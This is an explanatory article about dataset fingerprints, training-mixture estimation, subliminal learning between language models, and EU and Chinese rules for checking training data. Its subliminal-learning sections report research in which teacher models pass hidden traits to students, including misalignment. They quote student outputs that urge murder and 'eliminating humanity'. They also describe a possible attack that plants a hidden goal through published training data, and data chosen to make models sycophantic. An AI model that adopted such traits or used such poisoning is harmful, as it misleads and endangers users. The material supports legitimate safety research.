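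Real image datasets can differ in ways unrelated to what the pictures show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that an image's original size reveals much about which dataset it came from. Developers resize all images to the same dimensions before training, which leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. The researchers generated 1,000 meaningless textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and three trained classifiers assigned 75 to 83% of them to DataComp. When software grouped real images by content, without using the dataset names, the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time.

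That figure probably understates the differences in content, because such software groups images by whatever varies most, such as people versus products, and can miss a smaller difference between datasets. A simple classifier trained on the same content features reached 67%. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) also identifies the meaning and structure of the images as key factors. The classifiers probably use both content and traces of processing, and people can hardly see those traces.

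### Seven versions of the web

In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) applied the test to seven English text datasets. All seven came from Common Crawl, and their makers had processed them in similar ways, by detecting the language, filtering with simple rules and removing duplicates. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb had little further filtering. The makers of DolmaCC and RedPajama-V2 also removed the pages least like Wikipedia. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, the final dataset of the DataComp-LM project, had gone through stricter quality classifiers.

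Developers still train models on such datasets. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, lists FineWeb-Edu and a filtered version of DCLM-Baseline among the model's training data, and describes the English web datasets it uses as partially overlapping subsets of Common Crawl.

Mansour and Heckel fine-tuned a language model with 160 million parameters, very small by current standards, on 160 million tokens from each dataset. They then tested it on 8,192 new texts from each. The table shows its accuracy for some of the 21 pairs of datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

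| Pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| C4 and DolmaCC | 69.4% |
| FineWeb and RefinedWeb | 75.5% |
| FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu | 78.1% |
| C4 and FineWeb | 87.4% |
| C4 and RedPajama-V2 | 95.6% |
| FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline | 99.2% |

The result for FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu is especially informative because it isolates the effect of one filter. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, and the two datasets share every earlier processing step. Even a perfect copy of the filter would tell them apart with only about 95% accuracy, because roughly a tenth of FineWeb is also in FineWeb-Edu.

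Other pairs differ in more than their filters. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, so a text cannot be from C4 if it mentions Covid-19 or contains a word from C4's list of banned words. Mansour and Heckel attribute the differences to small choices in filtering and processing, but the dates of the crawls may also contribute.

### Two readers and 100 texts

To compare the classifier with people, Mansour and Heckel showed two machine learning researchers several texts from C4 and several from FineWeb, then asked them to sort 50 new texts from each. One of the paper's C4 examples advertises a barbecue class in Missoula, and one of its FineWeb examples asks for help with a Blu-ray player. Neither has an obvious link to its dataset. The two participants had an average accuracy of 63%, compared with 87.4% for the classifier.

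Someone guessing would get 63 or more out of 100 right only about one time in 170, so the researchers had probably noticed a difference. With 100 texts, luck could move their score by about 10 percentage points either way, too little to explain the 24-point gap. But that margin accounts only for the choice of texts. A test with two readers can't establish how much readers vary, or how well someone who works with C4 every day would do.

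The researchers also saw far fewer examples than the classifier, which had learned from roughly 335,000 C4 texts and 229,000 FineWeb texts, estimated from the datasets' average text lengths. More examples might have helped the researchers, although Liu and He's participants could browse examples without limit and were still far less accurate than the neural network.

People would probably do better on some other pairs of datasets. The software that extracted DCLM-Baseline's text often put a blank line between sentences, and a reader who knew this could recognise many of its texts at a glance. The human test therefore shows only that two experts with little practice missed most of what separates C4 from FineWeb.

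Reading texts one at a time makes their source harder to identify, because many texts carry only weak evidence of it and that evidence accumulates across texts. Choosing among C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, the classifier was right for 74.8% of single texts. When Mansour and Heckel joined texts from the same dataset into passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, accuracy rose to 95.2%.

### Rewriting the texts

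Mansour and Heckel altered the texts from C4 and FineWeb and trained a new classifier on each version to find out what the classifier was using to tell the datasets apart. For three of the versions, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite every text.

| Version of the texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, with the same format | 83.2% |
| Rewritten with the same length and content | 79.5% |
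| Rewritten with as little formatting as possible | 66.0% |
| Original words with the formatting removed | 72.4% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

No single feature explains how the classifier tells the datasets apart. Rewording the texts while keeping their format changed its accuracy little. Removing line breaks, list markers and extra spaces from the original texts lowered accuracy by 15 points, but it remained well above chance. A classifier that used only word counts, with no information about word order or layout, matched the two researchers' accuracy.

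These figures do not show how much each feature contributes. Rewriting with minimal formatting also shortened the average FineWeb text from 621 to 489 tokens and the average C4 text from 425 to 371. This gave the classifier less text to use and made the datasets more alike in length. The test on word counts used a simpler classifier, which may explain part of the drop.

Some of the datasets differ in subject matter. Mansour and Heckel had GPT-4o-mini sort samples into 13 subjects and found much more science and education in FineWeb-Edu, and more advertising in C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb than in the other four. But C4 and FineWeb covered a similar mix, so broad subjects probably explain little of the difference between them.

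Suh and Chang (2026) ran a stricter test in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, training classifiers to tell apart seven collections of chatbot conversations. They hid the chatbots' replies and deleted obvious markers, such as the placeholders one collection uses for names. A classifier still identified the right collection 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

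The researchers then selected conversations from three pairs of collections so that both sides of each pair had the same mix of topics, user goals, kinds of follow-up, and lengths. The classifier's accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 75% and 83%. Someone who compared the selected conversations on those categories would therefore miss the differences that the classifier detects.

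### From the data to the model's output

Small choices in building a dataset can leave traces that people miss, and Mansour and Heckel also found that models can reproduce these traces. They used three public models, each pretrained on one dataset: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM-Baseline, and a smaller model on FineWeb-Edu. They had each model generate text from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets assigned 89.15% of the generated texts to the dataset their model was pretrained on, close to its 89.76% accuracy on the original data.

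These three datasets were fairly easy to tell apart because DCLM-Baseline is so distinctive. Each model's output also differs from its training data, and other classifiers could tell the two apart about 90% of the time.

Some traces in a model's output do not come from its training data. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained several models on the same 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. A classifier trained on the models' output identified which of three model sizes had produced a text 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy was 46.1% for three models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. This does not undermine Mansour and Heckel's result, because their classifier was trained without any model-written text and so could not have learned a model's quirks.

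Suh and Chang's experiment had tighter controls. They fine-tuned copies of the same model to imitate the users in different collections of conversations. Each copy then talked to the same chatbot, with the same list of goals. A classifier trained on real conversations was right 59 to 75% of the time about which of two collections a copy had learned from.

Developers test chatbots with simulated users like these, so the choice of collection also affected conclusions about those chatbots. On school maths problems, one chatbot succeeded in 9.6% of conversations with one simulated user and 26.8% with another. Two chatbots did about equally well with a simulated user trained on WildChat, a collection of conversations from people using a free chatbot. But the larger chatbot succeeded in 24.8% of conversations and the smaller one in 14.4% when the simulated user was trained on ShareGPT, which consists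 of conversations that people chose to share.

The traces also affect how well a model handles text from other sources. Mansour and Heckel trained seven small models, one on each dataset. The model trained on a given dataset predicted that dataset better than the other six did. On FineWeb texts, for example, the model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 39.2, and the model trained on FineWeb had 34.4. An eighth model, trained on equal parts of all seven datasets, came second on every dataset and did best on two outside benchmarks. Mixing datasets reduces the effect of each one's peculiarities, but it cannot remove a bias that all of them share.

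### Estimating an undisclosed mixture

Models reproduce these traces, so their output also contains clues about undisclosed training data. An investigator can train a classifier on the likely sources, have the model write a few thousand texts from neutral prompts, and count how many the classifier assigns to each source.

Mansour and Heckel tried this on two models with published mixtures, using 2,048 texts from each. Most estimates were close, but the classifier confused C4 with the rest of Common Crawl. It assigned some texts to C4 even when the model had not been trained on C4 as a separate source.

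Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, correct for such confusion by first measuring the classifier's mistakes on texts of known origin. Suppose a classifier recognises 70% of book texts as books but also mistakes 5% of web texts for books. If books make up a share b of a model's output and web pages make up the rest, then:

share labelled as books = 0.70b + 0.05(1 − b)

If the classifier labels 18% of the texts as books, b is 20%.

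The correction fails when two sources are too similar. Suppose a classifier assigns 55% of C4 texts and 45% of other Common Crawl texts to C4. If it assigns 48% of a model's texts to C4, the estimated share of C4 is 30%. If it assigns 50%, the estimate rises to 50%, although chance alone could produce a two-point difference in a sample of 2,048.

Luo and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They measured overlap, the percentage of the mixture that the estimate places in the right category. Overlap for a version of Meta's first LLaMA model was 95.1% when they used six broad categories, but fell to 42.4% when they separated C4 from the rest of Common Crawl. Overlap was between 62% and 66% for three models with 17 categories of training data, and 30.4% for a model trained on 87 programming languages.

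The high scores for broad categories are less impressive because web pages dominate most mixtures. Web text actually made up 95.5% of OLMo 2's mixture, so answering "all web" would have scored 95.5%, higher than the method's 89.2%. On OLMo 3, the method scored 86.4%, higher than the 76.9% for answering "all web", but its estimates for the smaller sources were poor.

| Source | Actual share of OLMo 3's data | Estimate |
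|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.9% | 75.4% |
| Books | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| Code from GitHub | 7.1% | 12.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Scientific papers | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Wikipedia | 0.04% | 8.3% |

The method is therefore least reliable for small shares, which matter most to anyone looking for a neglected group. It did better in a test with small models whose training data the researchers had made 5%, 10% or 20% toxic, giving estimates of 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. Even so, an investigator has to name the category in advance and supply examples of it.

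The prompts also have to be neutral. With prompts about coding, overlap for an early OLMo model fell from 94.5% to 22.7%. Fine-tuning also changes what chatbots write, which makes their pretraining data harder to identify. When Mansour and Heckel tested fine-tuned versions of Falcon-7B and DCLM-7B, their classifier identified the right pretraining dataset for 89.1% of texts, compared with 97.4% before fine-tuning. More extensive training on human preferences could distort the estimates further.

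A chatbot's answers may contain clues about its fine-tuning data. Mansour and Heckel gave seven chatbots the same prompts from OpenHermes, a public fine-tuning dataset. A small classifier could tell most pairs of chatbots apart well by their answers, but did no better than chance at telling OpenAI's GPT-4o from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. A much larger classifier still misclassified 30% of those two models' answers. The two were easier to tell apart with prompts from two other collections. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek's fine-tuning data included GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes prompts. The evidence is circumstantial, since similar answers can have other causes.

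### Fingerprints and bias

In the first version of their paper, Mansour and Heckel called the differences between datasets "bias". They later changed the word to "fingerprints" so that readers would not think of social bias, such as gender or racial bias. For example, a blank line between sentences makes a dataset easy to recognise but harms no one. Liu and He similarly point out that a dataset of indoor furniture is mostly free of social bias but represents very little of the world.

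A serious bias can also be almost undetectable to a classifier. Mansour and Heckel point out that classifiers do poorly at telling apart two datasets that contain the same kinds of text in different proportions. The imaginary filter described earlier, for example, cut a dialect's share of the documents from 10% to 6.6%. If dialect is the only difference between the unfiltered and filtered datasets, the best strategy is to label every dialect text "unfiltered" and every other text "filtered". This correctly labels 10% of the unfiltered texts and 93.4% of the filtered ones, an average of 51.7%. A developer seeing that result could easily conclude that the filter had changed nothing important, but counting the documents by dialect would expose the bias.

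## Traits passed on through data written by a model

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. This method, called distillation, can produce a cheaper model that keeps many of the teacher's abilities. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) call it one of the most widely used techniques in language model development. The teacher's text may contain mistakes or bad advice, so developers often filter it by content before training the student.

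Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student model can acquire a trait of the teacher model that wrote its training data, even after a filter has removed every reference to that trait. Nature published the study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Web datasets are known to leave identifiable traces in the output of models trained on them, and this study shows that a model's output can also change the behaviour of the next model trained on it.

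### Owls in lists of numbers

The main experiment used two copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The researchers gave one copy, the teacher, a system prompt (instructions that precede a conversation) telling it to love owls. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384", and discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned the other copy on the remaining answers, without the system prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal.

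The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. Training on any list of numbers is therefore not enough to explain the preference.

The team also used a misaligned teacher, one that gives malicious or harmful answers. This time they removed numbers with bad associations too, such as 666 and 911. When someone complained about a husband, the student gave the advice that Live Science used as a headline, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. When the researchers asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the student proposed "eliminating humanity". *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar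 experiment with open models, in which 29.55% of answers were malicious.

The effect also appeared with computer code and step-by-step solutions to maths problems, which developers are more likely than random numbers to use for training a chatbot. For the maths problems, Cloud and colleagues kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. Students of the misaligned teacher still became misaligned, and the control students did not.

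### What reviewers and classifiers missed

Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and saw no sign of the traits. Language models could not reliably find them either, whether asked to classify the data or given many examples in the prompt. Cloud says in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones go with a trait.

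*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes a test with a simple classifier. Given one list from a biased teacher and one from a neutral teacher, the classifier would pick out the biased teacher's list about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If that difference is real, the evidence could add up over thousands of lists. But a reviewer would need lists from an unbiased copy of the same model for comparison, and would still not know what the trait was.

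Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano passed on traits to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Such tests with different models are the best evidence against a suggestion by Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who told Scientific American that the filters may have left some meaningful references to the traits in the data. If the numbers contained references to owls, any capable model should be able to pick them up. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same saved version of a model.

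Distillation can pass on a bias that nobody chose or even knew the teacher had, whereas the bias from a quality filter or a word list comes from a rule that a developer chose. A stricter content filter would not help, because there is nothing wrong with any single list of numbers. Social stereotypes can also pass from model to model in this way, according to *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026).

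Someone could also exploit the effect. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for Nature, told Live Science that an attacker could give a model a hidden goal, have it write useful training data and publish the data for others to use. He thought that at the largest companies, accidents were more likely than misuse.

### A small step towards the teacher

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and a student start with the same weights, training the student for one small enough step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, also moves its weights towards the teacher's.

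The algebra in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows why. While the two models are still close to each other:

step · (teacher's weights − student's weights) ≈ η × (teacher's output − student's output)²

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results, so the left side is positive if the step leads towards the teacher. On the right, η is the learning rate, a positive number that sets the size of the step. A square is never negative, so the step can't lead away from the teacher.

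For example, a model might have only two weights, a and b. Its number output is a + 2b and its owl score is 3a + b. Training has raised the teacher's owl score by changing both weights. The student then takes one step towards the teacher's number output, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| | a | b | Number output | Owl score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Teacher | 1.30 | 1.10 | 3.50 | 5.00 |
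| Student after one step | 1.05 | 1.10 | 3.25 | 4.25 |

The step changes b twice as much as a, because b has twice the effect on the number output. The student's owl score rises by 0.25, although its training had nothing to do with owls. Both sides of the formula equal 0.025. In a model whose owl score is 3a − 2b, the same step would lower the score from 1.00 to 0.95, which is why the teacher and student need a common starting point.

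The theorem doesn't guarantee that a student will acquire a particular trait, because the student can move closer to its teacher overall without doing so. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) also points out that the theorem covers only the first of many training steps.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Besides ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9, the network had a few extra outputs with no meaning. The researchers trained the teacher only on the digit outputs, but this also changed the extra outputs, because all the outputs depend on the same inner layers. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Li and colleagues report that such a student recognises digits substantially more often than the 10% expected from guessing, even though its training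 includes no real digits.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed this experiment over many steps. In this small network, at least, the push towards the teacher's ability was weak but stayed positive throughout training, not only at the first step, and it contributed to the result.

### How numbers could carry a preference

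The theorem does not show which features of a list of numbers transmit a preference for owls. Zur and colleagues suggested in 2025 that some tokens are entangled, so that anything that makes a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write, say, "087". Schrodi and colleagues then left entangled tokens out of the training data and still found the effect. They traced it to divergence tokens, the few places where teachers with different traits would write different next tokens. After "285, 57", for instance, a teacher told to love owls might write a 4 and one told to love cats a 9. Nief, Fu and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that excluding divergence tokens from training eliminated the effect.

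This locates the signal but doesn't explain why learning to write a few different digits should change a model's answers about animals. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the link is a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. They found that a prompt to love an animal affects the teacher much as such a vector would, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote, the numbers it produced lost nearly all their effect on the student. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the trait.

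This account also helps predict which traits will pass on. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make the original model favour those animals, and students did not come to favour them either.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that students clearly acquired a steering vector when the researchers had used one to bias the teacher, but not when they had used a system prompt. This result may conflict less with that of Blank and colleagues than it seems to, because the two teams worked mostly with different models and calculated their reference vectors differently. Blank and colleagues calculated theirs from the system prompt itself, while Hadley and Gultepe used requests for information about each animal.

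Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether the link between animals and numbers depends on meaning. A model told to love cats might write more nines, for example, because people say that cats have nine lives. If such associations carried the trait, random noise in the weights should obscure them, whereas if the links are accidents of the weights, noise should create more. Adding the same noise to teacher and student made the effect 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama. This favours accidental links, although the researchers do not claim that noise is the only cause.

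### Does it depend on LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artefact of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power. LoRA keeps a model's original weights fixed and learns a correction to add to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000, held in two narrow tables that are multiplied to produce the correction. A higher rank allows a more complex correction.

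The rank strongly affected how often Qwen2.5 named wolves. Before training, it named them in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves, it named them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the team fine-tuned all the weights. Blank and colleagues likewise found no effect from full fine-tuning in any of three models.

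But LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in the digit network, which was trained without it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports a stronger effect than usual from training only the embedding matrix, the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest results with OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose the method that service uses, and the service no longer offers these models. Even an effect limited to LoRA would matter, since many fine-tuning services use it.

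The training algorithm matters too. Blank and colleagues saw the effect with Adam, a common algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight. They saw no effect with plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, even when the student learned the numbers about equally well. They suggest that with plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large updates overwhelm a small but steady push towards the trait.

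### A different system prompt

The effect can also vanish when the system prompt changes. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on the wolf numbers with a prompt that called it Qwen, one that called it ChatGPT, or an empty one. They then tested each student with all three prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers at rank 32 that named wolves.

| Prompt during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with empty prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
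|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

Each student named wolves most often when tested with the prompt used in its training, except the one trained with an empty prompt. When tested with the ChatGPT prompt, that student named wolves 18.8% of the time, close to the 19.9% for the student trained as Qwen, so that rate probably comes from the ChatGPT prompt itself. The team found that training mainly changed how the student processes words that appear in both training and testing, such as "Qwen".

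Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect transmits traits unreliably. It is also hard to test for, because a developer who tested the Qwen student with an empty prompt would see little change, while users who kept the default prompt would hear about wolves half the time.

### Other traits, tasks and models

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the effect for animals, but its strength and direction varied. Some preferences for politicians passed on strongly. A Qwen student of a teacher told to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. But for elephants, dogs and tigers, training on the teacher's numbers made Qwen *less* likely to name the animal. Lists of chess moves had a weaker effect than numbers, and Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral, hardly changed.

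The students also changed in other ways. Qwen normally declined to name a favourite politician 20 to 25% of the time, but did so less often after training on a biased teacher's numbers. After the animal experiments, the share of its answers that were clean one-word replies fell from 99% to about half. A developer might notice such side effects before finding the trait.

Egan and colleagues found the effect in eight further tasks, including lists of names and summaries of news stories. With the summaries, a preference for whales was passed on almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never was. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports that a trait may be passed on strongly in one run and not at all in another that differs only in its random seed.

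Most of these traits are simple, as Nature Asia notes, and some of the shifts are small. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions was passed on in seven of eight models, with shifts ranging from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. The effect also occurs in models that handle images, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that it grew stronger as the student trained on more of the teacher's data. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait.

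Traits usually pass on weakly, if at all, between unrelated models, but Hu and colleagues found an exception. They used a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a model selects existing data instead of writing new data. A small model scored 740,000 pairs of answers by how well the preferred answer fitted an instruction to flatter users, and the team kept 25,000 of the best-fitting pairs. Pairs selected this way look unrelated to flattery, but training on them made other models more sycophantic too. The method resembles ordinary curation, which also relies on models' scores, but here the researchers chose the trait deliberately.

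### Finding the trait

Hu and colleagues developed SALVE, a method for inferring the system prompt that best explains a dataset. In theory, a teacher's actual prompt fits its data better than any other, at least when the data is unlimited and unfiltered. SALVE first replaces the words of the prompt with lists of numbers and adjusts these until the model predicts the data well. It then has the model repeat its system prompt in words and builds a readable version sentence by sentence, keeping the candidates that predict the data best.

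The test of SALVE used numbers from teacher models told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal, and one included the phrase "profound love for cats". LARGO, an earlier method that SALVE builds on, succeeded in 17 runs, and seven other methods never succeeded.

SALVE also recovered the animal from data that had hardly changed the students trained on it. Two Llama models, for example, barely responded to the usual training but acquired the preferences when the team added 16 random tokens or emojis to the system prompt in both training and testing. A dataset that is harmless in one developer's training run may therefore still pass on a trait in another's.

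With the flattery data, SALVE produced a prompt that pointed to the trait in at least one of three runs for almost every model, and its prompts for randomly chosen pairs were almost always generic. However, its prompts can include invented details. One included an instruction to give compliments, followed by a warning that the model was "very judgmental about carbs". Hu and colleagues tested only data built to carry a trait. In a more varied dataset, a single prompt may capture only the strongest influence.

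Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, searches for the trait in the student's weights. It needs several datasets from the same teacher, each for a different task. A developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the student's base model on each dataset and compares how the weights change. Changes in skills should vary from task to task, while the trait should appear in every copy to about the same degree. For example, three datasets might change a coding skill by 9, 1 and 2 units and a love of owls by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. The average change is larger for the skill (4) than for the trait (1), but dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.3 for the skill and 150 for the trait, so the trait stands out.

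In tests on Qwen2.5, the researchers used nine datasets to estimate the direction in the model's weights that corresponded to a preference for an animal, then removed it from a model trained on a tenth. This suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the task. When they instead moved the weights much further in that direction, the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. A developer could therefore discover the trait without guessing it first. But the method finds a direction even when there is no trait, and the researchers tested it only on animal preferences in one model, with LoRA at rank 8.

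Hadley and Gultepe found a possible way to check data before training. The changes the data would make to a model's internal activity correlated with the steering vector used to bias the teacher. However, they showed this only for teachers biased in this way.

A developer who already knows the trait can limit it during training. Liu and colleagues penalised the student whenever it moved too far towards the trait, which cut malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45% while barely reducing performance on the main task. Another method, liminal training, failed to stop the effect in Kitkana and Arora's digit network.

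Checking the student model after training can reveal some traits. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an audit that compares the student with trait-free students, without needing the teacher or any knowledge of the trait. It reliably found traits tied to a single word, but it could neither detect nor block a broader behaviour.

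## What the EU and China require of those who check training data

Researchers found most of the biases described so far on their own initiative, but the European Union and China have rules for developers who check their own training data. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires developers of certain systems to look for bias but doesn't specify a method or pass mark. A Chinese standard for chatbots and other generative AI services specifies an exact sample size and pass rate. However, its reviewers look for unacceptable items, so they can miss bias in a dataset where every item is acceptable on its own.

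### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 covers only high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers (the companies behind these systems) to examine their data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. Providers must take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. They must also identify gaps in the data and work out how to fill them.

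These duties cover how a provider labels and cleans its data, so they also apply to its filters. But the article doesn't require providers to keep or examine the data they filter out.

The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must suit the people and place the provider intends the system for, so a tool for sorting job applications in Portugal needs data that fits Portuguese applicants. The article doesn't specify how close the match must be. The experiment by AbdElazim and colleagues suggests that removing apparent errors can make data less representative.

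The Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in a different chapter. Article 10 therefore doesn't apply to a quality filter like GPT-3's or a word list like C4's just because a developer uses it to train such a model.

Providers of high-risk systems don't have to comply yet either, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their duties in July 2026. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses, instead of August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

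### Permission to use sensitive data

To find out whether a dataset underrepresents an ethnic minority, a developer has to know which people in it belong to that minority. EU data protection law generally prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, though ordinary data protection rules still apply to them.

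Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* shows the old and new text). The Digital Omnibus deleted the paragraph and moved the permission to a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and the providers and users of all other AI systems and models. The developer of a general-purpose model could now rely on Article 4a to test whether a quality filter removes more text by members of a religious minority than by other people, if the bias is likely to cause the kinds of harm listed in Article 10.

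Anyone who relies on the permission must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
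- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The European Union said it extended the permission because bias can also arise in systems outside the high-risk category and from the way organisations use a system. For those newly covered, the permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. The permission already applies, so providers of high-risk systems can start examining their data before they have to.

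### What the public summary leaves out

Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary is meant partly to help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data is, so that they can guard against discrimination. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

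The form reveals little about filtering. Providers report the amount of text left after pre-processing by choosing one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They don't have to report the amount before filtering, so readers can't work out how much text the filters removed or whose it was. Providers describe the demographic features of the data only if that information is readily available to them.

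The European Commission chose to keep "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" confidential to protect trade secrets. This helps explain why the summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic reveal so little about filtering. In one section of the summary, providers should explain how they remove illegal content. In another, those who used only part of a large public dataset should describe their "general approach" to selecting that part, which could reveal a quality filter but not its effect on different groups.

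Providers that crawl the web themselves must also list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. A small website would probably not be on the list even if the provider had used every page, so its absence would not show that a filter had removed it.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for these summaries in January 2026. They found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded the five documents on 242 criteria, such as whether each answer was clear and complete. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss model, got an A for transparency, and the Phi-4 document got a D.

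These grades measure how well a provider completed the form, not how balanced its data is. A summary from the company Bria scored 100% for transparency in six of eight sections. Bria's model used only licensed data, and providers have to disclose little about such data on the form. A licensed collection with hardly any women could have earned the same score.

### China's 4,000 items

China's current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and is mainly for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Its English version is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Its predecessor was TC260-003, a technical document from the national standards committee TC260, published as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

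Before collecting any data, a developer samples each proposed source, such as a website, and must not use the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collecting the data, the developer samples it again under the same rule, then filters all of it using methods such as keywords and classifiers. The standard then sets out two tests of the training data.

| Who or what checks | Minimum sample | Minimum pass rate |
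|---|---|---|
| People | 4,000 items | 96% |
| Software, such as keywords and classifiers | 10% of the data | 98% |

The 2024 document applies the same figures to the training data as a whole. The current standard applies them separately to text, images, audio and video, so a developer that uses all four must check at least 16,000 items by hand.

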